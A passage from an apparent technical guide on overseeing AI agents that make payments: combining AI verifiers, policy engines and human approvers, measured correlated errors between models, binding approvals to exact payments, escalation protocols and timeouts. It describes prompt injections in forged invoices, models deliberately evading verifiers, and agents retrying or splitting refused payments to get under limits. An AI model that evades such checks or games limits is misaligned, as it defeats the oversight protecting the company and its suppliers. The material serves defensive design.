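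Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code. On the same 102 tasks, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They ran both systems on an OpenAI model rather than an Anthropic one, so the 62.7% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The attacks were also fairly simple. A tool that recognises the sealed copy could behave well there and cause harm later.

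Nobody can rehearse a bank transfer this way, because the bank can't pay the criminal provisionally. The nearest equivalent is to give the verifier the same facts from the company's records that a human approver should see.

Letting a verifier read the agent's explanation can help because some actions make no sense without one. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details looks arbitrary until the agent explains that the supplier announced it in an invoice. But a criminal could make the same claim in a fake invoice, and the agent would repeat it in good faith. Capable models can also sometimes evade a verifier deliberately, and an explanation gives them another way to try.

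An agent's explanation can still help a verifier decide to block an action because, as Anthropic points out, the agent's reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless. A company could therefore let the verifier use the explanation as a reason to block an action, but never as a reason to approve one. If the agent claims that the supplier confirmed the new account by phone, the verifier should see finance's record of the call instead of the claim.

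If such a record exists, software can check the bank details against it with a written rule, which takes less computation than running a model. An AI verifier is more useful for actions that software can't reduce to a few recorded facts, such as sending a freely worded email.

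## Combining two checks so that they do not fail together

A policy engine, a human approver and an AI verifier each let some bad actions through, so a company may want two of them to check the same €48,000 payment. The value of the second check depends on how often it catches what the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those.

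Dual-channel verification (not a standard term) means requiring verdicts from two checks that the designer expects to fail for different reasons. For example, an AI verifier might compare the invoice with the purchase order while a clerk phones the supplier. Some arrangements look similar but lack this property:

- Asking the same check twice. If a model misreads an invoice, a second run of the same model will probably misread it too.
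- Keeping a backup for when the first check is down. This keeps payments moving, but only one check examines any given payment.
- Letting one check summarise for another. If an AI verifier writes the summary that the clerk reads, and leaves out the new account number, the clerk can't notice it. There are two verdicts, but only one of them comes from reading the invoice.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

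Let *m*ᴀ and *m*ʙ be the miss rates of checks A and B, and *f*ᴀ and *f*ʙ their false-block rates. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by A on an action doesn't change the probability that B errs on it.

If both checks must approve an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it, which happens at a rate of *m*ᴀ*m*ʙ. A safe action is stopped if either check blocks it, so the false-block rate is *f*ᴀ + *f*ʙ − *f*ᴀ*f*ʙ.

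If approval from either check is enough, the formulas swap, so the miss rate is *m*ᴀ + *m*ʙ − *m*ᴀ*m*ʙ and the false-block rate is *f*ᴀ*f*ʙ. Auto mode's classifier follows this rule, since a call runs if either of its two stages approves it.

With escalation on doubt, A decides the cases it rates as clear and passes the rest to B. If A approves a share *a* of harmful actions outright and passes on a share *d*, the miss rate is *a* + *dm*ʙ. Even a perfect B can't bring this below *a*, because B never checks the actions A approves outright, which are likely to include well-forged invoices.

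With two-out-of-three voting, an action goes ahead if at least two checks approve. For three checks with the same miss rate *m*, the combined miss rate is 3*m*² − 2*m*³, and the same formula applies to false blocks. A company can get the same decisions with less work by running two checks first and the third only if they disagree.

The table compares these rules for checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions and block 5% of safe ones. The escalation figures assume that A approves 4% of harmful actions outright and escalates 20%, and that A blocks 1% of safe actions and escalates 10%.

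| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 0.25% |
| Escalation on doubt | 6% | 1.5% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The best rule for combining two checks depends partly on whether stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Holding a payment, like stopping a train, causes delay but usually no lasting harm, so requiring both approvals suits payments. Voting is more useful for a system such as a flight computer, which has to keep producing an answer.

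### What two miss rates leave open

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9.5%. But the two rates alone are compatible with any figure from 0 to 11%. The testers stopped 143 commands, which could have included all 116 that the classifier missed. They could also have stopped only commands that the classifier had blocked anyway. In general, the joint miss rate *m*ᴀʙ lies within these limits:

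max(0, *m*ᴀ + *m*ʙ − 1) ≤ *m*ᴀʙ ≤ min(*m*ᴀ, *m*ʙ).

Two checks that each miss 10% could therefore miss nothing together, or the full 10%. A company can find out which only by running both checks on the same cases and recording where their errors overlap. Anthropic published enough to work this out:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

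In total, 110 commands (10.4%) got past both the classifier and the testers. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of six. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. Apparently, some commands that seemed harmless to the testers were also hard for the classifier to detect.

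The overlap matters less here than the testers' low catch rate. Even with independent errors, adding the testers would have reduced misses only from 11.0% to 9.5%. The experiment tested only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many more false blocks the pair would produce.

The same table shows the danger of letting a person overrule the verifier. If the testers could have released commands that the classifier blocked, and had made the same decisions as in the experiment, 916 of the 1,053 commands (87%) would have gone through, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. The 87% figure is probably too pessimistic, because real approvers may take more care when they know that a verifier has blocked an action. But a company that adds a human override is applying the "either may approve" rule to every action the verifier blocks, even if its design appears to have two layers of protection.

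### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two checks fail together. Knight and Leveson give the example of an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For the paying agent, the cause might be a false account number in the supplier file, since every check that relies on the file will accept it.

Safety engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate the effect on duplicated equipment such as pumps. Suppose each of two checks fails with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause. The probability that both fail is then approximately

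*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]².

With *q* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.2, this is 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. Multiplying the two failure rates would have given 1%.

The common-cause term also limits what further checks can achieve. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the joint failure rate only from 2.6% to about 2.1%. If better engineering cut each check's failure rate to 1% but left *β* unchanged, both would fail together about 0.2% of the time, roughly 20 times the rate under independence. Removing a shared cause can therefore be more worthwhile than improving either check. The 20% value for *β* is only an illustration, and this version of the model assumes equally reliable checks, so it doesn't fit a pair as unequal as the classifier and the testers.

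### Programs written independently

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

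They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. Their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Different training didn't prevent shared faults, since all the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

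The experiment covers one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and accused the critics of misdescribing their work. They had claimed only that multiplying the failure rates of multiple versions overstated their combined reliability, not that multiple versions were useless.

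A recent repetition with AI supports both parts of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running various models and had them write programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many used the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

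Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst group of three failed 419 times, because majority voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

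Testing can reveal cases where both checks fail together, but it can't prove that such cases are rare enough for the most dangerous uses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low rates life-critical systems need. A company that has measured a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each check shouldn't multiply them to claim a joint rate of one in a million.

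### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI models can make the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choice would have given about 13% and 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Models that graded other models also overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An AI verifier may likewise approve an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one.

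Researchers often summarise this overlap as an error correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always err together. A panel of *n* models then provides roughly as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of these may be cases where reasonable people disagree, because Kohli deliberately included ambiguous items.

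Kohli's results can also be used to test a rule that escalates an item only when models disagree. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 290 of those answers were correct. A company using this rule would have sent the other 681 items to a person and still accepted 29 wrong answers without review.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 91% to 93% of 400 cases. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and a majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for the individual models.

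If two verifiers each miss a share *q* of harmful actions, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then both miss a share *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.56, that is about 6%, so the second verifier catches only about four of every ten harmful actions that the first misses. These studies used quizzes and pairs of texts instead of tool calls, so the correlation for dangerous actions could be higher or lower.

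Choosing a very different model as the second check can help, but that model may make more errors of its own. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and much smaller open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. But the small models chose the wrong response about a third of the time. If both models must approve, a verifier that errs this often could block many good payments. Using copies of one model helps less. In the same study, two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in that test.

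Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so majority voting discarded correct answers that only a minority gave. A rule that stops an action after any objection would act on correct minority objections, but also on every mistaken one.

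### Are two checks safer than one?

The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Each check stops some harmful actions when used alone.
2. The two checks miss different actions.
3. Each works as well in the pair as it does alone.
4. The action stops whenever either check objects.

If either check can stop an action and each works as well as it did alone, the pair misses no more harmful actions than the better check would alone. Shared errors only reduce the benefit of adding a second check. The pair can be less safe than one check if somebody can overrule an objection, or if each check is done less carefully once they are combined.

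Two checks often miss the same actions because they rely on the same false record. If the policy engine, the AI verifier and the clerk's screen all take the account number from the supplier file, all three will approve the criminal's account, however different they are. The company should therefore choose different evidence before it chooses different checkers. The criminal may also have changed the phone number in the file, so a clerk who phones the supplier should use the number from a version that predates the latest edits.

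Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them, instead of relying on separate development to produce differences. A company can do the same by listing the records, models, instructions and people that each check depends on. Anything on both lists is a possible common cause of failure, including an ambiguous instruction. If the rules don't say whether "new account" includes an old account that the supplier has started using again, two verifiers may both choose the more convenient interpretation.

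Criminals can also look for weaknesses that both checks share. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of invoices doesn't show how well the checks work against an attacker who keeps changing an invoice until it passes. If the same forged letterhead can fool both verifiers, one successful forgery gets past both. A phone call requires a different kind of attack, because the criminal must deceive the real supplier or take over its phone line.

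The human approver may also see the AI verdict first, and automation bias can then make the human check less careful. Suppose the clerk simply accepts the verifier's approval in a share *c* of cases and checks properly in the rest. The joint miss rate is then

*m*ᴀ[*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ʙ],

assuming the clerk's own errors are independent. If both miss 10% and the clerk accepts half of the approvals unchecked, the pair misses 5.5% instead of 1%. None of the studies described here measured *c* for people approving an agent's actions.

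The remedy is to record the clerk's verdict before showing the verifier's. Hiding only approvals doesn't work, because the clerk will soon learn that no warning means the verifier has approved. The verifier may have detected something useful, such as a delivery address that doesn't match the order, so the software can show the verifier's objection after the clerk has decided and let the clerk change an approval into a hold.

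People may do each check less carefully because the other exists. The evidence is indirect. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may have relied on the later code review to catch problems, or thought the actions were harmless.

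A second check can lose its benefit if both checkers become moderately less careful. If two independent checks each slip from a 10% miss rate to about 32%, together they miss 10%, the same as one careful check. With a common-cause share of 20%, the benefit disappears once each misses about 27%. The company should give each checker a separate task, such as confirming the account and confirming the delivery, and measure each one's miss rate separately with planted cases. If it wants to raise the clerk's workload because an AI verifier has been added, it should first measure the pair's combined miss rate at that workload.

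### The Five Eyes recommendation

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partner agencies recommend agreement between several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and both agreement and human approval for high-stakes ones. The guidance doesn't define the two levels or require the agents to use different models or evidence, and it reports no measurements of how well such agreement works.

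For actions with moderate stakes, the measurements of correlated errors suggest that agreement between agents gives less protection than it seems. Using models from different companies would probably help somewhat, but the 0.56 correlation shows that such models can still share many errors. Combining a policy engine with one AI verifier seems a better choice for many actions, because a written rule and a model's judgement fail for more varied reasons than two models do. Nobody appears to have compared the two designs on the same agent actions.

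The agencies also recognise that a compromised agent can exploit consensus by spreading false information that the other agents accept. Elsewhere in the guidance, they advise organisations to confirm critical outputs against multiple sources. Applying that advice to the approving agents would fix much of the problem. For example, one agent could work from the invoice and another from the purchase order and delivery record.

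For high-stakes actions, requiring human approval "in addition to" agreement between agents is the right rule, because the person can block an action but can't release one that the agents reject. How much this helps depends on how the person checks. An approver who behaved like Anthropic's testers would catch only about 5% of what the AI verifier missed. An approver who phones the supplier gets evidence that none of the agents have, and might catch most of it.

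### Assigning checks to the paying agent's actions

A second check has to earn its cost on the harmful actions that the first one misses. With *π* again as the probability of harm and *L* as the loss, let *m*ʙ|ᴀ be the share of A's misses that B also misses. If B costs *C*ʙ per action, including its false blocks, it is worth adding when

*πm*ᴀ(1 − *m*ʙ|ᴀ)*L* > *C*ʙ.

In the earlier invented example, one in 100 changes of bank details is fraudulent and a review catches 80% of bad payments. For a €48,000 payment, the expected loss after one review is €96. A second check that costs €20 is worthwhile if it catches 80% of the remaining fraud, which saves an expected €76.80, but not if it catches only 5%, which saves €4.80.

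For a long-standing account, where one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the remaining expected loss is €9.60, so even a perfect second human review would cost more than it saves. An AI verifier that costs less than a euro per payment could still be worthwhile.

| Action | Checks | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a ledger code | Policy engine | One check, with a bookkeeper's review at the end of the month |
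| Pay €600 to a long-standing account | Policy engine, including the daily total | One check |
| Send a freely worded email to a supplier | Policy engine for recipient and attachments; AI verifier for the text | Both must approve |
| Pay €48,000 to a long-standing account | AI verifier compares order and delivery record; finance reviews the payment | Both must approve |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Clerk phones the supplier; software compares the confirmed account with the agent's entry; AI verifier looks for signs of fraud | All must approve |
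| Export the whole supplier file | AI verifier checks whether the task needs it; the person responsible for the data decides | Both must approve |
| Raise its own payment limit | Policy engine | Always refuse |

The company also needs a way to settle false objections, or a valid payment could wait forever. If a manager can dismiss the AI verifier's objection with one click, the rule becomes "either may approve" again, so the gateway should require new evidence that answers the objection. For example, if the verifier can't find a delivery record for the €48,000 order, the warehouse can confirm that the goods arrived, and the verifier can judge the payment again with that record.

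## Holding an action until a decision arrives

While the warehouse looks for the missing delivery record, the gateway must hold the €48,000 payment. It may release the payment only if somebody with authority approves, and it must send the payment unchanged and only once. Engineers describe such a procedure as a state machine, which lists the states an action can be in and who or what may move it from one to the next.

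| Change of state | Who may cause it | When |
|---|---|---|
| New → proposed | The agent | It writes the tool call |
| Proposed → pending | The gateway | The policy engine's verdict calls for approval |
| Pending → approved | A named approver | Finance accepts this exact payment |
| Pending → refused | A named approver | Finance objects |
| Pending or approved → expired | The gateway's clock | Nobody answers, or the approval goes unused for too long |
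| Approved → executed | The gateway | The bank confirms the payment |
| Approved → outcome unknown | The gateway | It has sent the order but received no reply |
| Outcome unknown → executed, or back to approved | The gateway or a person | The bank's records settle whether the payment went through |

The agent appears only in the first row. If it could also mark payments as executed, a deceived agent could close an invoice that nobody had paid. Refusal, expiry and execution are final, so another attempt must start as a new proposal.

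Sill's *Human in the loop* documentation describes how this commercial payment service holds a payment until a reviewer decides. Sill stores the payment and sends the agent HTTP status code 202, which means the server has accepted the request but not completed it. If the reviewer approves, the payment goes through the usual settlement process. If the reviewer refuses or the request times out, Sill writes a signed record and charges no one. The agent must not treat the 202 as success, or it might tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

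### The Human Escalation Mechanism

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a much more detailed procedure. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sato submitted it as an individual, so it has no formal standing. The draft is still changing: Sato left the definitions of the possible decisions out of version 05, restored them in version 06, and only edited the wording in version 07, from September 2026. The rules on waiting and timeouts described here come from version 04, from June.

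Ten kinds of event start an escalation, and most of them put the agent's session on hold at once:

- A written policy calls for approval.
- The agent declares that it is unsure.
- A monitored value crosses a threshold.
- Somebody suspends or abandons the wider project, or it fails.
- The laws of two jurisdictions conflict.
- The agent comes across evidence of grave harm.
- The agent comes across evidence of illegal activity.
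- The resource budget won't cover the task, is running low, or has run out (three separate triggers).

The triggers for harm, illegality and budgets must not depend on the agent's stated confidence. Sato argues that a badly calibrated or manipulated model may report no uncertainty when a person is needed, which is consistent with the overconfidence Kaddour and colleagues measured. If one of these triggers fires while the agent reports confidence, the log records the discrepancy.

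The component that enforces HEM sends the request to the first person on an ordered list of approvers. While the request is pending, it rejects every call from that session that would change anything, before evaluating the policy. The agent can still read records and make plans. The ban stops the paying agent from editing the supplier file while finance considers the payment, but it also delays every other invoice in the session. Giving each invoice its own session would avoid this delay, but in AgentCore it would also reset the daily total. A colleague or a second agent might still edit the supplier file if the system treats the file and the payment as separate objects.

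The approver can choose among six decisions:

- **Approve.** The component evaluates the policy again and executes the action if the policy permits it.
- **Approve with constraints.** The approver adds conditions, such as a time limit, to that evaluation.
- **Redirect.** The approver rejects the proposed action and authorises a different one.
- **Terminate.** The session ends and the agent loses its authority to act.
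- **Defer.** The approver gets more time, once per request.
- **Approve with payment.** The approver grants a larger budget, if a shortage caused the hold.

This list has no option to deny the action. Version 05 added one, but only for requests to clarify or confirm an action. When an ordinary policy rule causes the hold, an approver who objects has to redirect the agent or terminate the session. Termination requires a written reason and approval usually doesn't, so refusing a payment can take more work than approving it. A company adopting HEM should classify payments as actions that need confirmation, so that approvers can deny them directly.

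HEM also requires the software to describe the consequences of each option without loaded words such as "unfortunately", and to list the options in random or alphabetical order. Random order is better, since alphabetical order will usually put "Approve" first.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

Rosenberg, White and Jennings proposed CHEQ in an Internet-Draft of October 2025. As Sato describes it, the agent chooses to ask for confirmation, prepares the request and has it delivered to a person, who confirms or denies the action. HEM holds the action whether or not the agent requests confirmation.

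With CHEQ alone, a prompt injection in the invoice could persuade the agent not to ask for approval. But if the payment system refuses any large payment that lacks a valid confirmation, a payment the agent sends without asking won't go through. Security therefore depends more on whether the enforcement point requires proof of approval than on who starts the approval request. Sato also allows CHEQ to deliver HEM's requests, so the two protocols can work together.

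### Tying an approval to one exact payment

An approval is only useful if it covers the payment that the bank eventually receives. The gateway can ensure this with a digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of an account number produces a completely different digest. For a payment, the gateway might compute

*d* = *H*(tool, account number, amount, currency, invoice number),

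where *H* is the hash function. The approver then signs *d* together with their identity, an expiry time and a number that the gateway never reuses. Just before sending the order, the gateway makes five checks:

1. The digest of the order it is about to send equals *d*.
2. The signature belongs to someone who may approve this amount.
3. The approval hasn't expired.
4. Nobody has used the approval before. The gateway marks it as used before sending the order, so that two orders sent at once can't share it.
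5. The policy engine permits the payment on current facts.

A digest reveals changes only to the data it covers. In the earlier example, the agent edits the supplier's bank details an hour after finance approves the payment. If the digest covers only "pay €48,000 to supplier 217", and the payment system looks up the account when it sends the money, the digest still matches and the criminal gets paid. Including the account number in the digest makes the first check fail, and the payment goes back to finance.

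HEM's binding is looser than this. The approver's signature covers the request's identifier, the approver's identity, the decision and the time, but not the payment's parameters. The request has to summarise the agent's intended action, but Sato doesn't specifically require it to include the account number. After approval, the agent may submit the action again, quoting the identifier of its original goal. HEM compares what the agent does with what it declared, but "pay supplier 217" would describe both payments. The signature also doesn't cover any constraints the approver adds. Unless something else protects the message, an attacker who can alter it could raise a limit from €10,000 to €100,000 without invalidating the signature.

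*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) proposes tying each change to an authorised request. It also proposes recording the responsible participant separately from the actor who logged in, which helps when an assistant clicks on a manager's behalf. Okutomi describes the proposal as an intentionally incomplete design note.

The fifth check is needed because circumstances can change while the payment stays the same. A colleague may have paid the invoice by hand at two o'clock, or the supplier may have reported a break-in to its email system. HEM evaluates the policy again when the approval arrives, and a denial overrides the approval. A payment that then waits in a queue until evening needs another evaluation just before it is sent.

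Repeating the evaluation doesn't help if the approval switches off the relevant rule. In the Cedar policy shown earlier, setting *approved* to true disables the whole "review" policy, including its check on the daily total. Suppose the company has paid nothing that day when finance approves the €48,000 at noon, and has paid €39,000 to others by five. Cedar would still allow the payment, which would bring the day's total to €87,000, a figure finance never considered. The gateway should therefore store the facts that the approver saw and request approval again if they have changed for the worse.

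### Retrying without paying twice

If the connection drops after the gateway sends the order but before the bank replies, the payment's outcome is unknown. Treating it as failed could lead the gateway to pay twice.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across every attempt at one payment. The bank executes the first order with a given key and returns that order's result for any later order with the same key. The gateway should derive the key from the supplier and the invoice number. If each attempt had a new random key, the bank could pay the same invoice twice. A key made from the supplier and the amount would block a second genuine invoice for €600 from the same supplier. Retries with the same key count as a single use of the approval.

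If the bank doesn't support such keys, the gateway has to record the order before sending it, then search the bank's records if the reply is lost. An empty result isn't conclusive at first, because the order may still be in transit. If the records stay unclear, a person should settle the case, since paying the supplier a day late usually costs less than recovering a duplicate payment of €48,000.

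### Approval on a separate device

If the approval request appears in a window the agent can write to, a deceived agent could change the wording. An agent that controls the approver's browser could click the approve button. Out-of-band approval avoids this by using a channel the agent can't reach. One standard for it is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which an application asks an identity provider to contact a person directly, usually on their phone.

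IBM describes a design it built with Auth0, which sells identity software, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it needs a person's approval. If approval is needed, Auth0 sends the request through CIBA to the person with authority to give it. For the riskiest actions, that person also has to tap a YubiKey, a small device that holds a secret signing key.

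A valid signature proves that somebody's device signed a particular message, and the tap is good evidence that a person was physically present. This makes the approval very hard for an agent or a remote attacker to forge. But a colleague could use a borrowed key unless it also requires a PIN or a fingerprint, so a tap alone does not support IBM's claim of proof that "a specific, verified human authorized the action". The tap is tied to the payment only if the signed message contains the payment's digest.

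A signature also doesn't show that the approver understood the request or phoned the supplier. A key without a screen can't show what it is signing, so the approver has to trust the display on another device. IBM's example of a request is "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", which would read the same if a criminal had replaced the vendor's account number. In the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

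The delivery channel can be another weak point. HEM signs each request, but Sato acknowledges that an ordinary messaging service may not be able to check the signature. Someone who controls that service could then change the request before the approver reads it.

### When nobody answers

Each approver in HEM gets a set time to answer, which must be at least 60 seconds. If that time runs out, the next person on the list should get the request within 30 seconds. If delivery fails, the request moves to the next person immediately. An approver may defer once, by no more than the original time. With three approvers who have 15 minutes each, the list runs out after about 45 minutes, or about 91 minutes if everyone defers.

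Version 07 can end an approver's turn sooner. Sato has the software prompt a silent approver every five minutes by default and end the turn at the third unanswered prompt. A clerk who is waiting on the phone to reach the supplier could lose the case by not touching the screen.

When the list runs out, HEM either suspends the action, which is the default, or ends the session. Both options fail closed, so the action doesn't happen without an answer. HEM also permits failing open, or letting the action proceed, through automatic approval after a single approver's timeout. The company must choose this in advance and can't choose it for high-value actions or those that a policy sent for approval.

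The costs of the two choices are easy to compare. Let *π* again be the probability that the payment is harmful and *L* the loss if it is, and let *D* be the cost of delaying a good payment. Failing open is cheaper if

(1 − *π*)*D* > *πL*.

In the earlier invented example, 1% of changes to bank details are fraudulent, so a €48,000 payment after such a change should wait unless the delay costs more than about €485. For a long-standing account, where one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the threshold is only about €48, which a modest late fee could exceed.

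This calculation understates the danger of failing open because a criminal can choose when to act. If payments go out whenever the approver doesn't respond, the criminal can send the invoice on a Friday night or keep the approver busy. Fraud will then be more common among unanswered requests than the average of one in 1,000. Failing closed is the right default for payments, especially after a change of bank details.

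### When waiting causes harm

The argument for failing closed assumes that nothing serious happens while the action is on hold. One of Sato's own examples shows how this assumption can fail. An agent managing a congested network proposes a repair that would breach a service guarantee to a premium customer. HEM halts all routing changes in the affected part of the network until an engineer answers. The engineer then permits changes that affect only other customers' traffic. But until that answer arrives, the congestion continues and the agent can't make even the harmless changes.

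It would be better to authorise a limited emergency measure in advance. The operator could let the agent reroute ordinary customers' traffic at once, and require approval only for the premium customer's. The agent would have to take this measure before asking for approval, since the ban on changes would otherwise block it too. For the agent that makes payments, a supplier's threat to stop deliveries tonight would be a similar emergency. The company could let it send the €48,000 to the supplier's old account, which the company has paid many times. If the supplier really has closed that account, the bank will normally return the money.

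Some decisions have no safe temporary measure. In another example, an agent proposes bringing forward a patient's next cycle of chemotherapy, which an oncologist has to decide. Version 07 requires human approval for medical, aviation and nuclear decisions, and no operator can switch this off. That is sensible, because software shouldn't change a cancer treatment just because someone missed a message. But the rule doesn't ensure that a doctor is available. If the decision is due within an hour, the hospital has to set the timeouts so that a doctor on duty gets the request well before then.

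The hospital could also notify several doctors at once and accept the first answer. This is faster than going down a list, but the doctor who answers first may not be the most careful.

When the hold begins also matters. If a budget is running low, HEM lets the agent continue to the next "natural breakpoint", where it can stop without leaving a task half done. The paying agent should likewise stop between invoices, rather than between sending a payment and recording it in the ledger. Once the budget is exhausted, HEM stops the agent immediately, even if it has not reached a breakpoint.

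### An approver with too many requests

HEM also guards against approval fatigue. Sato gives the example of a purchasing agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the approver's time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under three. HEM then stops accepting approvals from that person for 30 minutes by default.

This pause requires a "Human Readiness Score" below 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one further warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each. The score is a weighted average of five measures: response time (25%), variety of decisions (20%), written reasons (20%), length of the session (20%) and signs of emotional strain (15%).

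With these default weights, the score can miss an obvious case. Suppose that early in a session an approver approves ten requests in a row, each in under three seconds and with the same response. The first two measures fall to zero. If the other three stay at 1, the score is 0.55, which triggers neither a pause nor a warning, because a warning requires a score below 0.55. The score falls to 0.35 only if the approver also omits every recommended written reason. A company could catch more of these cases by letting very fast approvals trigger the pause on their own.

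A pause also doesn't slow the agent's requests. At the rate in Sato's example, about 16 more would arrive during the 30 minutes. The company should limit how many requests an agent can send and combine similar ones, for instance by presenting 40 routine payments to unchanged accounts as one list with a total. Such lists should exclude payments to changed accounts, because an approver could easily overlook them there.

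Criminals can also exploit holds to block the company's work, for example by sending 200 fake invoices that all need review. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often an agent can escalate on its own initiative. For holds that the policy causes, the company could limit each supplier's pending requests so that a flood from one doesn't delay payments to the others.

### After a refusal

When finance refuses the payment, the agent should stop, revise its proposal or take a safer route, depending on the reason. If the invoice is a forgery, the agent should stop work on it and leave the supplier file unchanged. If the amount is wrong, it can submit a corrected payment for a new approval. If only the new account is in doubt, paying the old account may be the safer route. HEM's "redirect" decision lets the approver choose a safer route directly. The policy engine still checks the replacement,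 and if the engine denies it, the approver can choose again.

The danger is that the agent keeps trying until some version of the action passes. After a denied request for clarification, HEM bars the agent from submitting the same action in that session unless it declares a "materially distinct" goal. This is a weak barrier, because a language model can easily describe the same payment in new words. Another of Sato's rules, which is more useful, can require a person's confirmation once an agent has retried an action more than three times. The approver then sees the result of every earlier attempt.

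Comparing digests won't catch a revised attempt either, since any change to the payment produces a new digest. If a €48,000 payment to a long-standing account is refused, the agent could pay €24,000 today and €24,000 tomorrow. Each payment is below the €25,000 limit and, if there are few other payments that day, within the daily total, so the policy engine would allow both. The gateway should attach the refusal to the invoice and hold every later payment for that invoice, whatever the amount.

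The refusal should also give the agent something useful to do without revealing the limit. An agent that reads "Refused because the amount exceeds €25,000" learns how to get around the rule, even if it is only trying to finish its task. A better message is "Finance has refused this invoice. Do not pay any part of it. You may ask the supplier for a corrected one."

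## Suspending an agent and revoking its access and computing

Refusing a payment blocks that payment but leaves the agent running. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier about the €48,000 invoice, learns that the note about a new bank is a forgery, and then finds that the agent has changed four other suppliers' account numbers since the morning. The company now has to stop the agent, which can mean several things.

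Pausing the run stops the harness from starting further steps, and the agent can later continue where it left off. Scripts it has already started keep running, and its keys still work. Suspending the agent's identity stops the company's login system from issuing it new tokens, which are temporary keys that a program presents with each request. Tokens it already holds may still work. Revoking a credential disables one key or token without affecting the agent's others.

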